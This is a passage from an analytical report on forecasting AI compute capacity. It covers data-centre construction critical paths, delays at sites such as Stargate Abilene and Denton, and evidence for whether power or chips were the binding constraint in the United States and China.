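The site opens in month 49 because the final tests need the grid connection. The transformers could arrive 15 months late without delaying the opening, and the racks could be installed 19 months late. Planners call this spare time slack. If the owner installs the racks as soon as the halls are ready, 100,000 chips will sit idle for 19 months, and the owner will lose about $175 million worth of computing each month.

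Suppose the owner now pays for faster construction. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which used satellite images to follow 138 American projects due in 2025, found that typical build times had fallen by five months. Meta went further and put GPUs in climate-controlled fabric tents while the concrete of the permanent buildings was still curing. Saving five months on construction would not change the example site's opening date, as the second row of the next table shows. Each column gives the month in which its chain ends.

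| Plan | Electricity | Transformers | Building, cooling and racks | Site opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 33 | 29 | **49** |
| Build five months faster | 48 | 33 | 24 | **49** |
| Use on-site turbines, build at the original speed | 24 | 33 | 29 | **34** |
| Also start without the main transformers | 24 | – | 29 | **30** |
| Also build five months faster | 24 | – | 24 | **25** |

Replacing the grid connection with small turbines cuts 24 months from the electricity chain but only 15 from the opening date, because the transformers then take longest. If the turbines can feed the halls without the main transformers, construction takes longest. The five months saved on construction bring the opening forward by the same amount only in that case.

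In the last plan, two chains end in the same month, which makes a delay to the opening more likely. If each chain has an even chance of being on time or four months late, and the delays are independent, there is only a one-in-four chance that both are on time. The opening is then delayed by an average of three months, although each chain alone averages two.

An owner with chips already in storage can use this schedule to work backwards from the date the chips should be running. If that date is a year away, the longest remaining chain of steps must take no more than 12 months, however much of the other work is complete.

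### How long real sites take

Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt includes projections as well as finished work. The one-year figure was xAI's own forecast for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI (2025) concluded that build times can be two years or less.

To measure build times, Epoch AI looks for when land clearing becomes visible, when the site first shows signs of operation, and when its facility power reaches 1 GW. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, provided that the power and cooling equipment is in place by then.

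Build time measured from land clearing leaves out the search for land, the permits and any time spent in the grid queue before then. In the example schedule, land clearing would come in about month 9, so a site that opened in month 49 would have a measured build time of 40 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data centre. A forecaster who assumes a site will open two years after its announcement will therefore usually be too optimistic.

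Even forecasts for sites well under construction can be too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. A year later, its database listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, and New Carlisle had also passed 1 GW of facility power. Meta's Prometheus site, which was expected to pass 1 GW in May, had 676 MW of IT power. It would need a PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of almost 1.5 to reach 1 GW. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reached 1 GW about four months later than forecast.

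### Stargate Abilene

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build data centres for OpenAI. At Abilene, its most advanced site, Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

Crusoe (2024) announced a 200 MW data centre there in July 2024, as the first phase of a campus that could grow to 1.2 GW. Workers had started clearing land at the end of May. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) said it expected to energise the first two buildings by the end of June and to complete all eight by mid-2026.

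Epoch AI's timeline shows how the site grew:

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | 8 (estimated) | 824 MW |

The first two buildings are almost exactly the size of the example site, with about 100,000 chips. They took 19 months from land clearing to full operation, compared with 21 months from the start of construction in the example schedule. Energising a building only means connecting its power, so they were probably less than six months late. The last two buildings may not be running yet. Oracle gave no date for them in September, and Epoch AI's estimate assumes they kept pace with an earlier building.

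Abilene avoided the longest step in the example schedule because the land already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and enlarged in 2024. Epoch AI judged this enough for the first two buildings. But it also estimates their facility power at about 300 MW, so at full load they may need additional power from the on-site gas plant.

According to Lockwood, the developers applied in January 2025 to build that 360.5 MW gas plant and described it as backup. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* describes the supply as a mix of grid power and large-scale gas generation. The gas plant could run only about two of the eight buildings, which need about 150 MW each, so the later ones depended on a new 1 GW substation. The substation looked nearly complete in January 2026.

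By 24 March, the third and fourth buildings and the gas plant looked finished in overhead images. A month later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operating, which meant that only the first two buildings were running. The images don't show whether the other two were waiting for racks, tests or the substation.

In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion that would have taken the site to 2.1 GW, and Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering the space. Oracle called the reports about the site "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*.

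Within three weeks, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft on the adjacent land, with its own power plant. That brought the planned total back to 2.1 GW. The expansion had changed tenants, so subtracting it from a forecast of the country's capacity would have been a mistake.

Crusoe expects to energise Microsoft's first building in mid-2027. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, regulatory filings list September 2027 as the completion date for that building's data hall and November for the second building's. The data hall completion dates are better for forecasting when chips will run.

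### A late building in Denton

CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, installs chips for OpenAI at a site owned by Core Scientific in Denton, north of Dallas. Core Scientific is converting the site from a bitcoin mine into a data centre. A bitcoin mine already has a large electricity supply, so the conversion was more likely than the grid to set the opening date.

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists a start date of 1 November 2024 and a completion date of 29 December 2025. Summer rain and wind then kept contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025).

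At the end of December, the site had 67 MW running, about a quarter of the roughly 260 MW that CoreWeave had contracted for. It reached 131 MW by March and 262 MW by July, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*. The whole project was therefore about six months late, and the lost concrete work accounts for only two of those months. Permits and a redesign for Nvidia's new racks also caused delays.

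Filling a finished hall with working chips also takes time. Epoch AI's figures imply that 67 MW could run about 26,000 of Denton's chips. In mid-January, CoreWeave had a little over 16,000 online, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026).

CoreWeave could do little to speed up a building it didn't own. It had tried to buy Core Scientific for $9 billion, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal, Bisnow reported.

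### Workers, neighbours and moratoriums

In November 2025, Crusoe said that 7,000 electricians, builders and other tradespeople were coming to Abilene every day, according to W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Few towns can supply that many workers. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that large companies are paying inflated wages in Abilene and housing workers on site. Industry executives also complain of a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters, according to Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026*, which summarises an Ars Technica article.

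A labour shortage can slow construction, cooling and rack installation at the same time. If those tasks took 20% longer at the example site, the racks would be ready in month 33 instead of month 29. Under the original plan, the opening date would stay the same because the site has to wait for the grid anyway. Under the plan to start on turbines without the main transformers, the opening would slip from month 30 to month 34. Factory-built sections reduce the number of skilled workers a site needs, and some of the companies paying those wages in Abilene are now starting to use them.

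Opposition from neighbours can cause longer delays. A Gallup survey in March 2026 found that 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project but often adds months of hearings.

Oracle's New Mexico campus is the main example. The state's environment department received about 7,155 comments on the air permits for the campus's gas turbines. It ordered a public hearing and moved its target decision date from April to July 2026, citing the comments and the applicant's plan to change its filings. The State Land Office also refused to let the site's gas pipeline cross state land, so switching from turbines to fuel cells didn't end the delay.

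New York has gone further than any other state. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that pauses state environmental permits for a year for data centres able to use 50 MW or more. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* reports that the state's grid queue held nearly 12 GW of data centre requests in May.

New York has hardly any large data centres (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to*, 2026), and requests are a poor guide to what developers will build. One large proposal is a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County. Governor Kathy Hochul's staff expect her data centre moratorium to affect projects that still need certain state permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

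The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June, with a lower threshold of 20 MW (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). As of early September, Hochul had not yet decided on the bill (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026).

A one-year pause in permits doesn't always delay a site by a year. Under the original plan for the example site, it would push the racks from month 29 to month 41. The grid connection wouldn't arrive until month 48, so the opening date would stay the same if the utility kept working during the pause. A site that had turbines and didn't need the main transformers would open 12 months later. The pause therefore does the most harm to developers who have already found a way around the grid queue.

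Earlier moratoriums had little effect on capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centres and only early proposals. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, and developers had planned less than 5 MW there in any case.

### Announced megawatts

Developers can announce a site long before they can build it. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, totalling more than 30 GW, that developers had said would open in 2026. By April it thought about 200 of them, totalling around 10 GW, were likely to do so. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* cites a database in which 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not yet started construction.

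Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes an announcement as a claim on power, land, equipment and political permission. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, almost five times the state's record demand. One developer announced a 5 GW campus in Texas called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no sign of construction in satellite images.

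They take a project more seriously once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land control, a definite source of power and approved permits. They also look for deposits on equipment that takes a long time to arrive. Most of the missing capacity in Bloomberg's report on delayed sites had never reached that stage.

Projects under construction also fall behind schedule. Tom's Hardware reported in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* that SynMax expected major projects to miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months. The companies denied it. The developer QTS, which is unusual in publishing the status of its projects, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that had missed its 2025 deadline and was still under construction in early 2026, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers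 may be delayed*.

### Checking from above

Satellite images let an outsider check a developer's schedule. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, taken every few days, show when workers clear land and finish roofs. Sharper commercial images, in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less, show the individual cooling units and fans that Epoch AI uses to estimate power. Permit filings add planned dates, floor areas and sometimes the size of a gas plant.

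Images of rooftop chillers can be more informative about when a data center will open than an executive's promise. In September 2025, an executive on Nebius' New Jersey project said its first 50 MW building was about to be delivered. Images from mid-December showed workers still installing the chillers for half of the building, so at most 25 MW could have been running.

Images are much less useful for telling whether a finished building has chips in it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* originally put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power in April 2026. Epoch AI corrected this to 0.3 GW after Oracle said that only 200 MW of IT power was operating. It then moved its opening date for the third and fourth buildings to late May.

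Oracle was probably still filling Building 4 with GPUs in June. It delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in its quarter from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Deliveries in the previous quarter therefore came to about 69,000, fewer than the roughly 100,000 that two buildings hold.

Chip types are even harder to identify from above. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its view of which chips were inside a Huawei site in Wuhu and cut its estimate of the site's computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*). Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed.

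A forecaster can use images of a site to estimate the maximum number of chips that could be running there. For example, a building with no chillers on its roof in December is very unlikely to be full of working chips in January. A company statement or a count of delivered GPUs can then help show how close the site is to that maximum.

### From a delay to a number of idle chips

If chips keep arriving while a site is late, the number in storage depends on how fast they arrive and how long each one waits:

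**idle stock = delivery rate × average wait**

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the number of idle chips as the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If 10,000 chips arrive each month and wait five months, 50,000 are idle at any time. The law applies in this form once arrivals and departures balance. When a delay begins, the number of idle chips grows by 10,000 a month and reaches 50,000 after five months.

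The backlog also takes time to clear. If technicians can install 20,000 chips a month once the site opens, and another 10,000 arrive each month, the backlog shrinks by 10,000 a month. Some chips will still be in storage almost five months after the power comes on.

The average wait has to include chips that don't wait at all. If a company sends four-fifths of its chips straight to working halls and the rest wait ten months, the average wait is two months. With deliveries of 10,000 chips a month, that leaves 20,000 idle.

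At the largest sites, even short delays can leave many chips idle. Oracle's 131,000 GPUs in a quarter come to about 44,000 a month, so if chips arrived at that rate and waited one month for a substation, about 44,000 would be idle. The formula also works in dollars. At Amazon's reported $3 billion of Nvidia racks a month, each extra month of average waiting would add $3 billion to the stock in its warehouses.

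### Why few idle chips can hide a power shortage

A company that knows its building will be late can postpone delivery of its chips or send them to another site with suitable power and cooling. In December 2025, Oracle delayed several of OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED. With that much notice, it could probably reschedule many of the chip deliveries.

Another customer can also take over capacity at a delayed site. Microsoft reduced its contracts with CoreWeave because of the delays at Denton, and OpenAI later agreed to rent servers there, according to iTiger's *US AI Data Center Narrative Shifts*. Companies seldom disclose where they redirect chips, so it is hard to tell how often redirecting them keeps them out of storage.

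Postponing a delivery saves the owner from paying for chips that can't run, but it doesn't add computing capacity. The table compares three companies five months after the first delay begins. Each had planned to add 10,000 chips a month.

| Company | Power | Chips | Idle | Running, compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes delivery on time | Five months late | On time | 50,000 | 50,000 fewer |
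| Postpones delivery | Five months late | Postponed five months | 0 | 50,000 fewer |
| Can't buy chips | On time | Five months late | 0 | 50,000 fewer |

If two companies are equally short of power, one may fill a warehouse with chips while the other postpones delivery. An outsider who sees only the second company's stock couldn't distinguish it from a company that has plenty of power but can't buy chips.

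High utilisation does not show that power is plentiful. Oracle reported that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use in the quarter to August 2026, and that demand for AI computing was growing faster than supply. The percentage leaves out any chips that Oracle would have installed if more buildings had been ready.

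## Judging which input is scarce now

When neither the stock of idle chips nor the utilisation rate shows what is holding a company back, a forecaster can ask a more direct question. Which single input, if the company had more of it tomorrow, would put more chips to work? If each input comes in units large enough for one chip, the test has a simple form:

**scarcity of an input = extra chips running ÷ extra units of that input**

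The result is 1 for the binding constraint and 0 for every other input. But if a company has exactly 50,000 chips and enough power for exactly 50,000, the result is 0 for both, because adding only chips or only power would not let the company run more chips.

Near-ties of this kind are probably common. Companies order chips to match the data halls they expect to have, since a surplus of either wastes money. A month's delay to the substation or to the chips then determines whether the company is short of power or chips. Two well-informed people can therefore disagree about which input is scarce without either being far wrong.

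An input can relieve a shortage only once it is available, so a turbine due in 2028 doesn't help in 2026, even if the order is firm. A forecaster interested in next December should ask how much an extra unit of each input would help that month.

### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can't give a company an extra substation to see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

Chips in storage suggest that a company lacks something else it needs to use them, but they don't show whether that is power, cooling or a finished hall. Some stock is normal. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, assume that chips from Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, take four months to go from sale to use. The age of the stock is more useful evidence of a shortage than its size, because a year in storage is much longer than this normal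 delay.

A customer who rents a chip by the hour gets one that is already installed, powered and cooled. A high rental price therefore shows that running chips are scarce, but not which input is limiting their supply.

Comparing the rent with the price of the hardware can help show which input is scarce. At the example site, servers and networking cost about $6 billion, or $60,000 per chip. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is $1.37 an hour. At a rent of $2.40 an hour, the owner has $1.03 left for electricity, the building, staff, interest and profit. If the rent rises by $1 an hour, each chip brings in about $44,000 more over the five years. The forecaster can then look at who gets that money.

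| Rent of a running chip | Price of an uninstalled chip | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising by a similar amount | Chips are scarce |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Powered halls are scarce |
| Falling | Falling | Demand is weak, or supply has caught up |

The price used for an uninstalled chip should be its resale price if possible. A chipmaker with too many orders may ration chips among its customers instead of charging more, so its own prices can stay flat during a severe shortage.

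The rent also depends on the contract and the provider. In *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale*, a panel discussion from the data storage company WEKA, one speaker said a GPU could rent for 50 cents an hour if the provider was free to take it back. Another thought the largest cloud companies charged two to three times as much as smaller ones. The average rent can therefore rise because customers have moved to safer contracts or bigger providers.

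Comparing rental prices between countries can also mislead. In 2024, McMorrow and Olcott reported that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States (the article is listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘AI economics’ directory*). American export controls were restricting China's supply at the time. Someone who looked only at rents would have concluded that chips were more plentiful in China.

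Companies are also paying extra to get power quickly, which suggests that power is scarce. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft signed contracts for over 5 GW of on-site generation in 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google had been the most reluctant of the large companies to burn gas on site, but it is now installing 930 MW of turbines at one off-grid campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming.

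The size of the premium matters more than its existence. A chip at the example site needs 3 kW, so if its work is worth $2.40 an hour, an owner with idle chips would gain by running them at any power price below 80 cents a kilowatt-hour. A company that hasn't bought its chips yet would have only $1.03 an hour left after paying for each one, or 34 cents a kilowatt-hour, and that would also have to cover a building. Offers near 80 cents would therefore be strong evidence that chips are idle for lack of power. Offers of 10 or 15 cents could come from a company insuring itself against a late grid connection.

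These contracts also reflect what buyers expect to lack when the equipment arrives, so Microsoft's 5 GW is better evidence about shortages in 2027 and 2028 than about shortages when it signed.

Supplier backlogs have the same problem, since they can be long for every input at once. Exponential View's *Ten things I'm thinking about AI* (2025), a newsletter, mentioned Nvidia's $500 billion backlog and sold-out memory, yet concluded that energy was the real obstacle. Chip and transformer backlogs can't be compared until both are in the same unit. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, $500 billion of orders would need about 19 GW of IT power, or 23 to 27 GW of facility power. A forecaster can compare that with the capacity due to open while Nvidia fills the orders. Some of the orders may be duplicates, because buyers who fear rationing have a reason to order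 more than they need.

Executives know far more than outsiders about their own shortages, but they speak to investors, suppliers and governments who can help them. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports that OpenAI has urged the US government to expand electricity generation massively, which would benefit OpenAI. A statement therefore deserves more weight when it is awkward for the speaker.

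### The winter of 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, Satya Nadella appeared on a podcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nadella was asked whether there would be a surplus of computing capacity within two or three years, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. He replied that the biggest issue was power, which he described as "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power".

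Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* has the longest quotation from Nadella. He first said, hypothetically, that if a company can't build fast enough, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". He then added, "In fact, that is my problem today." He explained that the problem was not the supply of chips but that "I don't have warm shells to plug into".

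TechRadar joined the two parts of Nadella's remark and reported that Microsoft has "a bunch of chips" in inventory. That is a reasonable reading of "that is my problem today", but Nadella didn't say how many chips there were or how long any had waited. His firm claim was that Microsoft lacked warm shells.

A warm shell is a finished building with power and cooling in place. Microsoft could have lacked one because the grid connection or a transformer was late, the roof was unfinished, or the cooling system hadn't passed its tests. The Tom's Hardware headline about electricity is therefore narrower than the remark. More power stations might not have put any of Microsoft's chips to work.

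Nadella had an obvious reason to talk about power. He was being asked about a glut, and saying that Microsoft couldn't build fast enough made it seem less likely to have overbuilt. But admitting that the company had bought chips with nowhere to put them was also embarrassing, which makes the remark more credible.

Two months later, C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, reported the opposite. He had spent three or four months asking cloud companies whether their demand was real. On an earnings call on 15 January, an analyst asked him whether electricity might limit the construction of data centres (TSMC, 2026). Wei replied that one of his "customers' customers" had told him it started working on its power supply five or six years earlier. It now told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", and that he should solve this before paying attention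 to anything else.

Wei said TSMC had also looked into the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and summed up the findings as "so far, so good". He called TSMC's own capacity "very tight" and expected the company to work through 2026 and 2027 to narrow the gap with demand.

This evidence is second-hand and comes from a company with an interest in the answer. A cloud company gains if TSMC builds too many factories, because TSMC bears the cost and chips become cheaper. Wei also had to justify a spending plan of $52 to $56 billion to investors, and admitted he was "very nervous" about it.

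The explanation about early planning is only partly convincing. Grid power usually takes four to five years to arrive, so a company that asked for it in 2020 would be getting it at about the time Wei spoke. But in 2020 ChatGPT was more than a year from release, so few companies can have requested enough power for the sites they wanted by 2026.

Still, silicon was in short supply, and a chip factory can take as long to bring into use as a substation. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory but had to install the tools and didn't expect high-volume production until the second half of 2027.

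Both Nadella and Wei's customer may have been right. If Microsoft's halls were full on the day of the podcast, it could not have used 10,000 more chips, but another warm shell would have let it run chips it already had. A rival with spare halls could have run 10,000 more chips but would have gained nothing from another substation. Nadella and Wei were also talking about different dates. Microsoft had to install chips that TSMC had already made, while Wei was deciding how many factories to build for later years.

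*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. But the paper starts from this premise, so it can't count as independent support for Nadella. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* makes the more useful point that delivering power where companies need it matters more than how it is generated, which is also closer to what Nadella described.

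That winter, the scarce input was most likely powered buildings at Microsoft and chips at some other large buyers. Across the industry as a whole, the two probably set similar limits. The shortage of chips and memory later in 2026 suggests that Wei's customer was right about what would happen next.

### Can buyers pay their way out of a power shortage?

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued in their newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it, so AI companies can afford sources that other customers would reject as too expensive. They argued that suppliers will find ways to deliver power quickly if AI companies are willing to pay for it.

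At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for one chip at the example site costs 18 cents an hour, and the hardware costs $1.37 an hour. Tripling the price of electricity adds 36 cents an hour, or about $3,150 a year, and raises the combined cost by 23%. A chip that starts a year earlier does about $21,000 of extra work, so an owner could pay the tripled price for five years and still earn more than by waiting.

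Ostrovsky argued similarly in July 2026, adding that American power generation has been flat for decades mainly because demand was flat too. On this view, the lack of growth is poor evidence that the country can't build more capacity.

Events have partly supported the argument. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) recall a SemiAnalysis forecast, then nearly two years old, that power demand from American AI would rise from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW in 2026. They consider it very accurate. They also describe AI companies responding to the resulting shortage by installing gas generators on their own sites. Many buyers thus got through a real power shortage by spending money.

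The main objection is that buyers can't quickly get more equipment from a full factory by paying more. The largest manufacturers are booked for three to four years, so a higher bid mostly changes who gets the equipment. OpenAI was willing to pay, but Vaughan, who covers energy and AI for The Information, reported that transformers were so hard to get that a manager there almost considered having the company assemble its own.

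Outbidding others works less well as a buyer's share of the market grows. When data centres bought 2% of American power equipment, they could have doubled their purchases by taking about 2% of what everyone else was buying. At the 40% share that Wood Mackenzie expects by 2030, doubling would mean taking two-thirds of what everyone else would buy. Utilities, factories and their political representatives would resist long before that. Ostrovsky notes that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, not far below the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025.

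A company that can't get a large turbine can choose another on-site power source, and the factories that make these sources won't all be full at once. Google, for example, has ordered both turbines and fuel cells. But a shortage of switchgear or transformers can delay most of these sources at the same time.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives typical waits of tens of weeks for H100s, one to two years for a data centre, and one to three years for a very large one. As companies build bigger sites, more of the schedule is work that extra money can speed up only a little.

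The argument also assumes that buyers have money, which for now is easier to get than equipment or time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 analysis that found capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But an August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing.

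How far Ho and colleagues are right therefore depends on the time horizon. Over three to five years, suppliers can expand and buyers can redesign their sites, so today's grid queue is not a ceiling on American AI. Over one year, most of the turbines and transformers that will arrive are already on order. An owner of idle chips can still buy someone else's place in the queue, but this may not increase the number of chips running nationwide.

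### China has the opposite shortage

In China, power is plentiful and chips are scarce. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people everywhere treated energy "as a given", according to Fortune (2025). In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that China leads in energy, while the G7 and its partners dominate in semiconductors.

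*China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, an article in the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that China added 434 GW of wind and solar power in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage. The two figures are not directly comparable because the US figure includes storage. Even at a quarter of their rated output, China's additions would average over 100 GW, more than three times what all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would draw.

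Engineers' choices also suggest which input is scarce. American operators cap their chips to save power. Huawei links large numbers of weaker chips with optical connections and accepts higher power use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that this makes sense for a company without a power constraint.

Chips are in short supply. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, September 2026) reports that Huawei put its overseas plans on hold because it couldn't meet demand at home. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia, partly because export controls limit its access to manufacturing technology.

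The same test applies to the chip itself. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has access to 1/73 as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia in 2026, and expects this to rise to 1/11 by 2028. More processors would not give Huawei more accelerators without the memory to go with them. As memory becomes less scarce, the weaker performance of each Huawei chip becomes the larger problem.

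The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. At 1.78 kW of facility power each, the same as an H100, these chips would need about 5.3 GW. China would have to find data center space for them, but the power they need is a small fraction of the generating capacity it adds in a year.

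Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In satellite images, Cottier and Bye found four buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Blurred colours over the fans in some images showed that the blades were turning, and vapour above a cooling tower was another sign of operation. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026.

Cottier and Bye estimate that those three buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100. The total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, and the top of the range would be about 12%. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* had raised its estimate for that site to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents,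 which puts Horinger at between 5% and 6% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger uses about 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is roughly 14% of the 1,246 MW listed for Colossus 2 in November. Each megawatt at Horinger therefore does about half as much computing as one at Colossus 2, or less. The rest of the gap in total computing comes from Horinger's smaller size.

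The small size doesn't by itself prove that Huawei lacked chips to fill a larger site. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips, rather than counting them, by multiplying what the cooling could support by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area. If that share applies to Huawei's three working buildings, they have about 54 MW to spare, enough for some 36,000 more Ascend chips. Huawei could then use extra chips immediately, the reverse of Microsoft's position in November 2025. But the vacant racks may be in other companies' halls, or in halls that can't cool AI servers. Cottier and Bye left out the campus's northern zone because it has so few cooling towers. Huawei's low output is stronger evidence of a chip shortage than the vacancy rate is.

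Construction at Horinger hasn't been especially fast either, despite plentiful power. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the site took 34 months to reach 170 MW, while Abilene took 19 months to reach 206 MW. Huawei may have had little reason to finish halls before it had chips to put in them.

### Weighing conflicting signs

A forecaster who finds evidence of both a chip shortage and a power shortage can work through it in this order.

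1. Choose one company and one date. Much of the disagreement in the winter of 2025 to 2026 came from comparing Microsoft's halls in November with another company's chip orders for the following years.
2. Convert everything to the number of chips it could support on that date, and leave out anything that will arrive too late.
3. Look for signs that come in pairs. Old chips in storage and full halls suggest a shortage of sites. Empty halls with working power and cooling, at a company still waiting for deliveries, suggest a shortage of chips. Either half of a pair could have an innocent explanation.
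4. Ask how much more likely each sign would be under one explanation than the other. Suppose the two shortages seem equally likely at first, and the company has chips that have waited six months. If that is four times as likely when sites are scarce, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose its chief executive also complains about power, but would be almost as likely to do so in a chip shortage, with a ratio of 1.2. The odds rise only to 4.8 to 1, or 83%.
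5. Count each original source once. Dozens of articles about Nadella's chips all go back to the same few sentences on a podcast.
6. If the estimates for chips and sites are within the margin of error of each other, forecast the total from both and don't name a winner. With 90,000 to 110,000 chips and power for 85,000 to 115,000, the central forecast should be somewhat below 100,000, because whichever turns out lower will set the total.

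## Forecasting the next change of constraint

Since 2023, the main limit on the number of working accelerators has moved from chip packaging to power and buildings, then to wafers and memory. By late 2026 it may have been moving back to power. Sam Altman described the pattern in February 2026: "It goes back and forth. Right now, again, it's chips." Anyone forecasting two or three years ahead has to predict at least one more change.

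### Packaging, then power

An accelerator combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging joins them on one base with very short, dense wiring. Nearly every leading accelerator uses a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, and TSMC couldn't expand its CoWoS capacity fast enough when demand rose sharply.

*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, names packaging as the binding constraint on chip production in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the worst of the shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. The two accounts don't really conflict, because Epoch AI's charts begin in 2024 and can't show whether 2023 was worse. By the end of 2025,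 TSMC had expanded enough for the four companies' share to fall to 80–85%.

CNAS says that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. But it cites the CSIS paper that assumes a power shortage, so Colossus 1's rented turbines, the empty halls in Santa Clara and Nadella's complaint about warm shells are better evidence for this. According to Longport, Morgan Stanley also concluded in October 2025 that the bottleneck had moved from chipmaking and packaging to buildings, power, cooling and memory.

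In the second half of 2025, while executives were talking about power, the four chip designers were already using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory.

### Wafers and memory

By March 2026, the industry was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase", according to the SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Supply was tightest at N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre manufacturing processes. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their new accelerators to N3, which had until then been used mostly for phone and computer chips.

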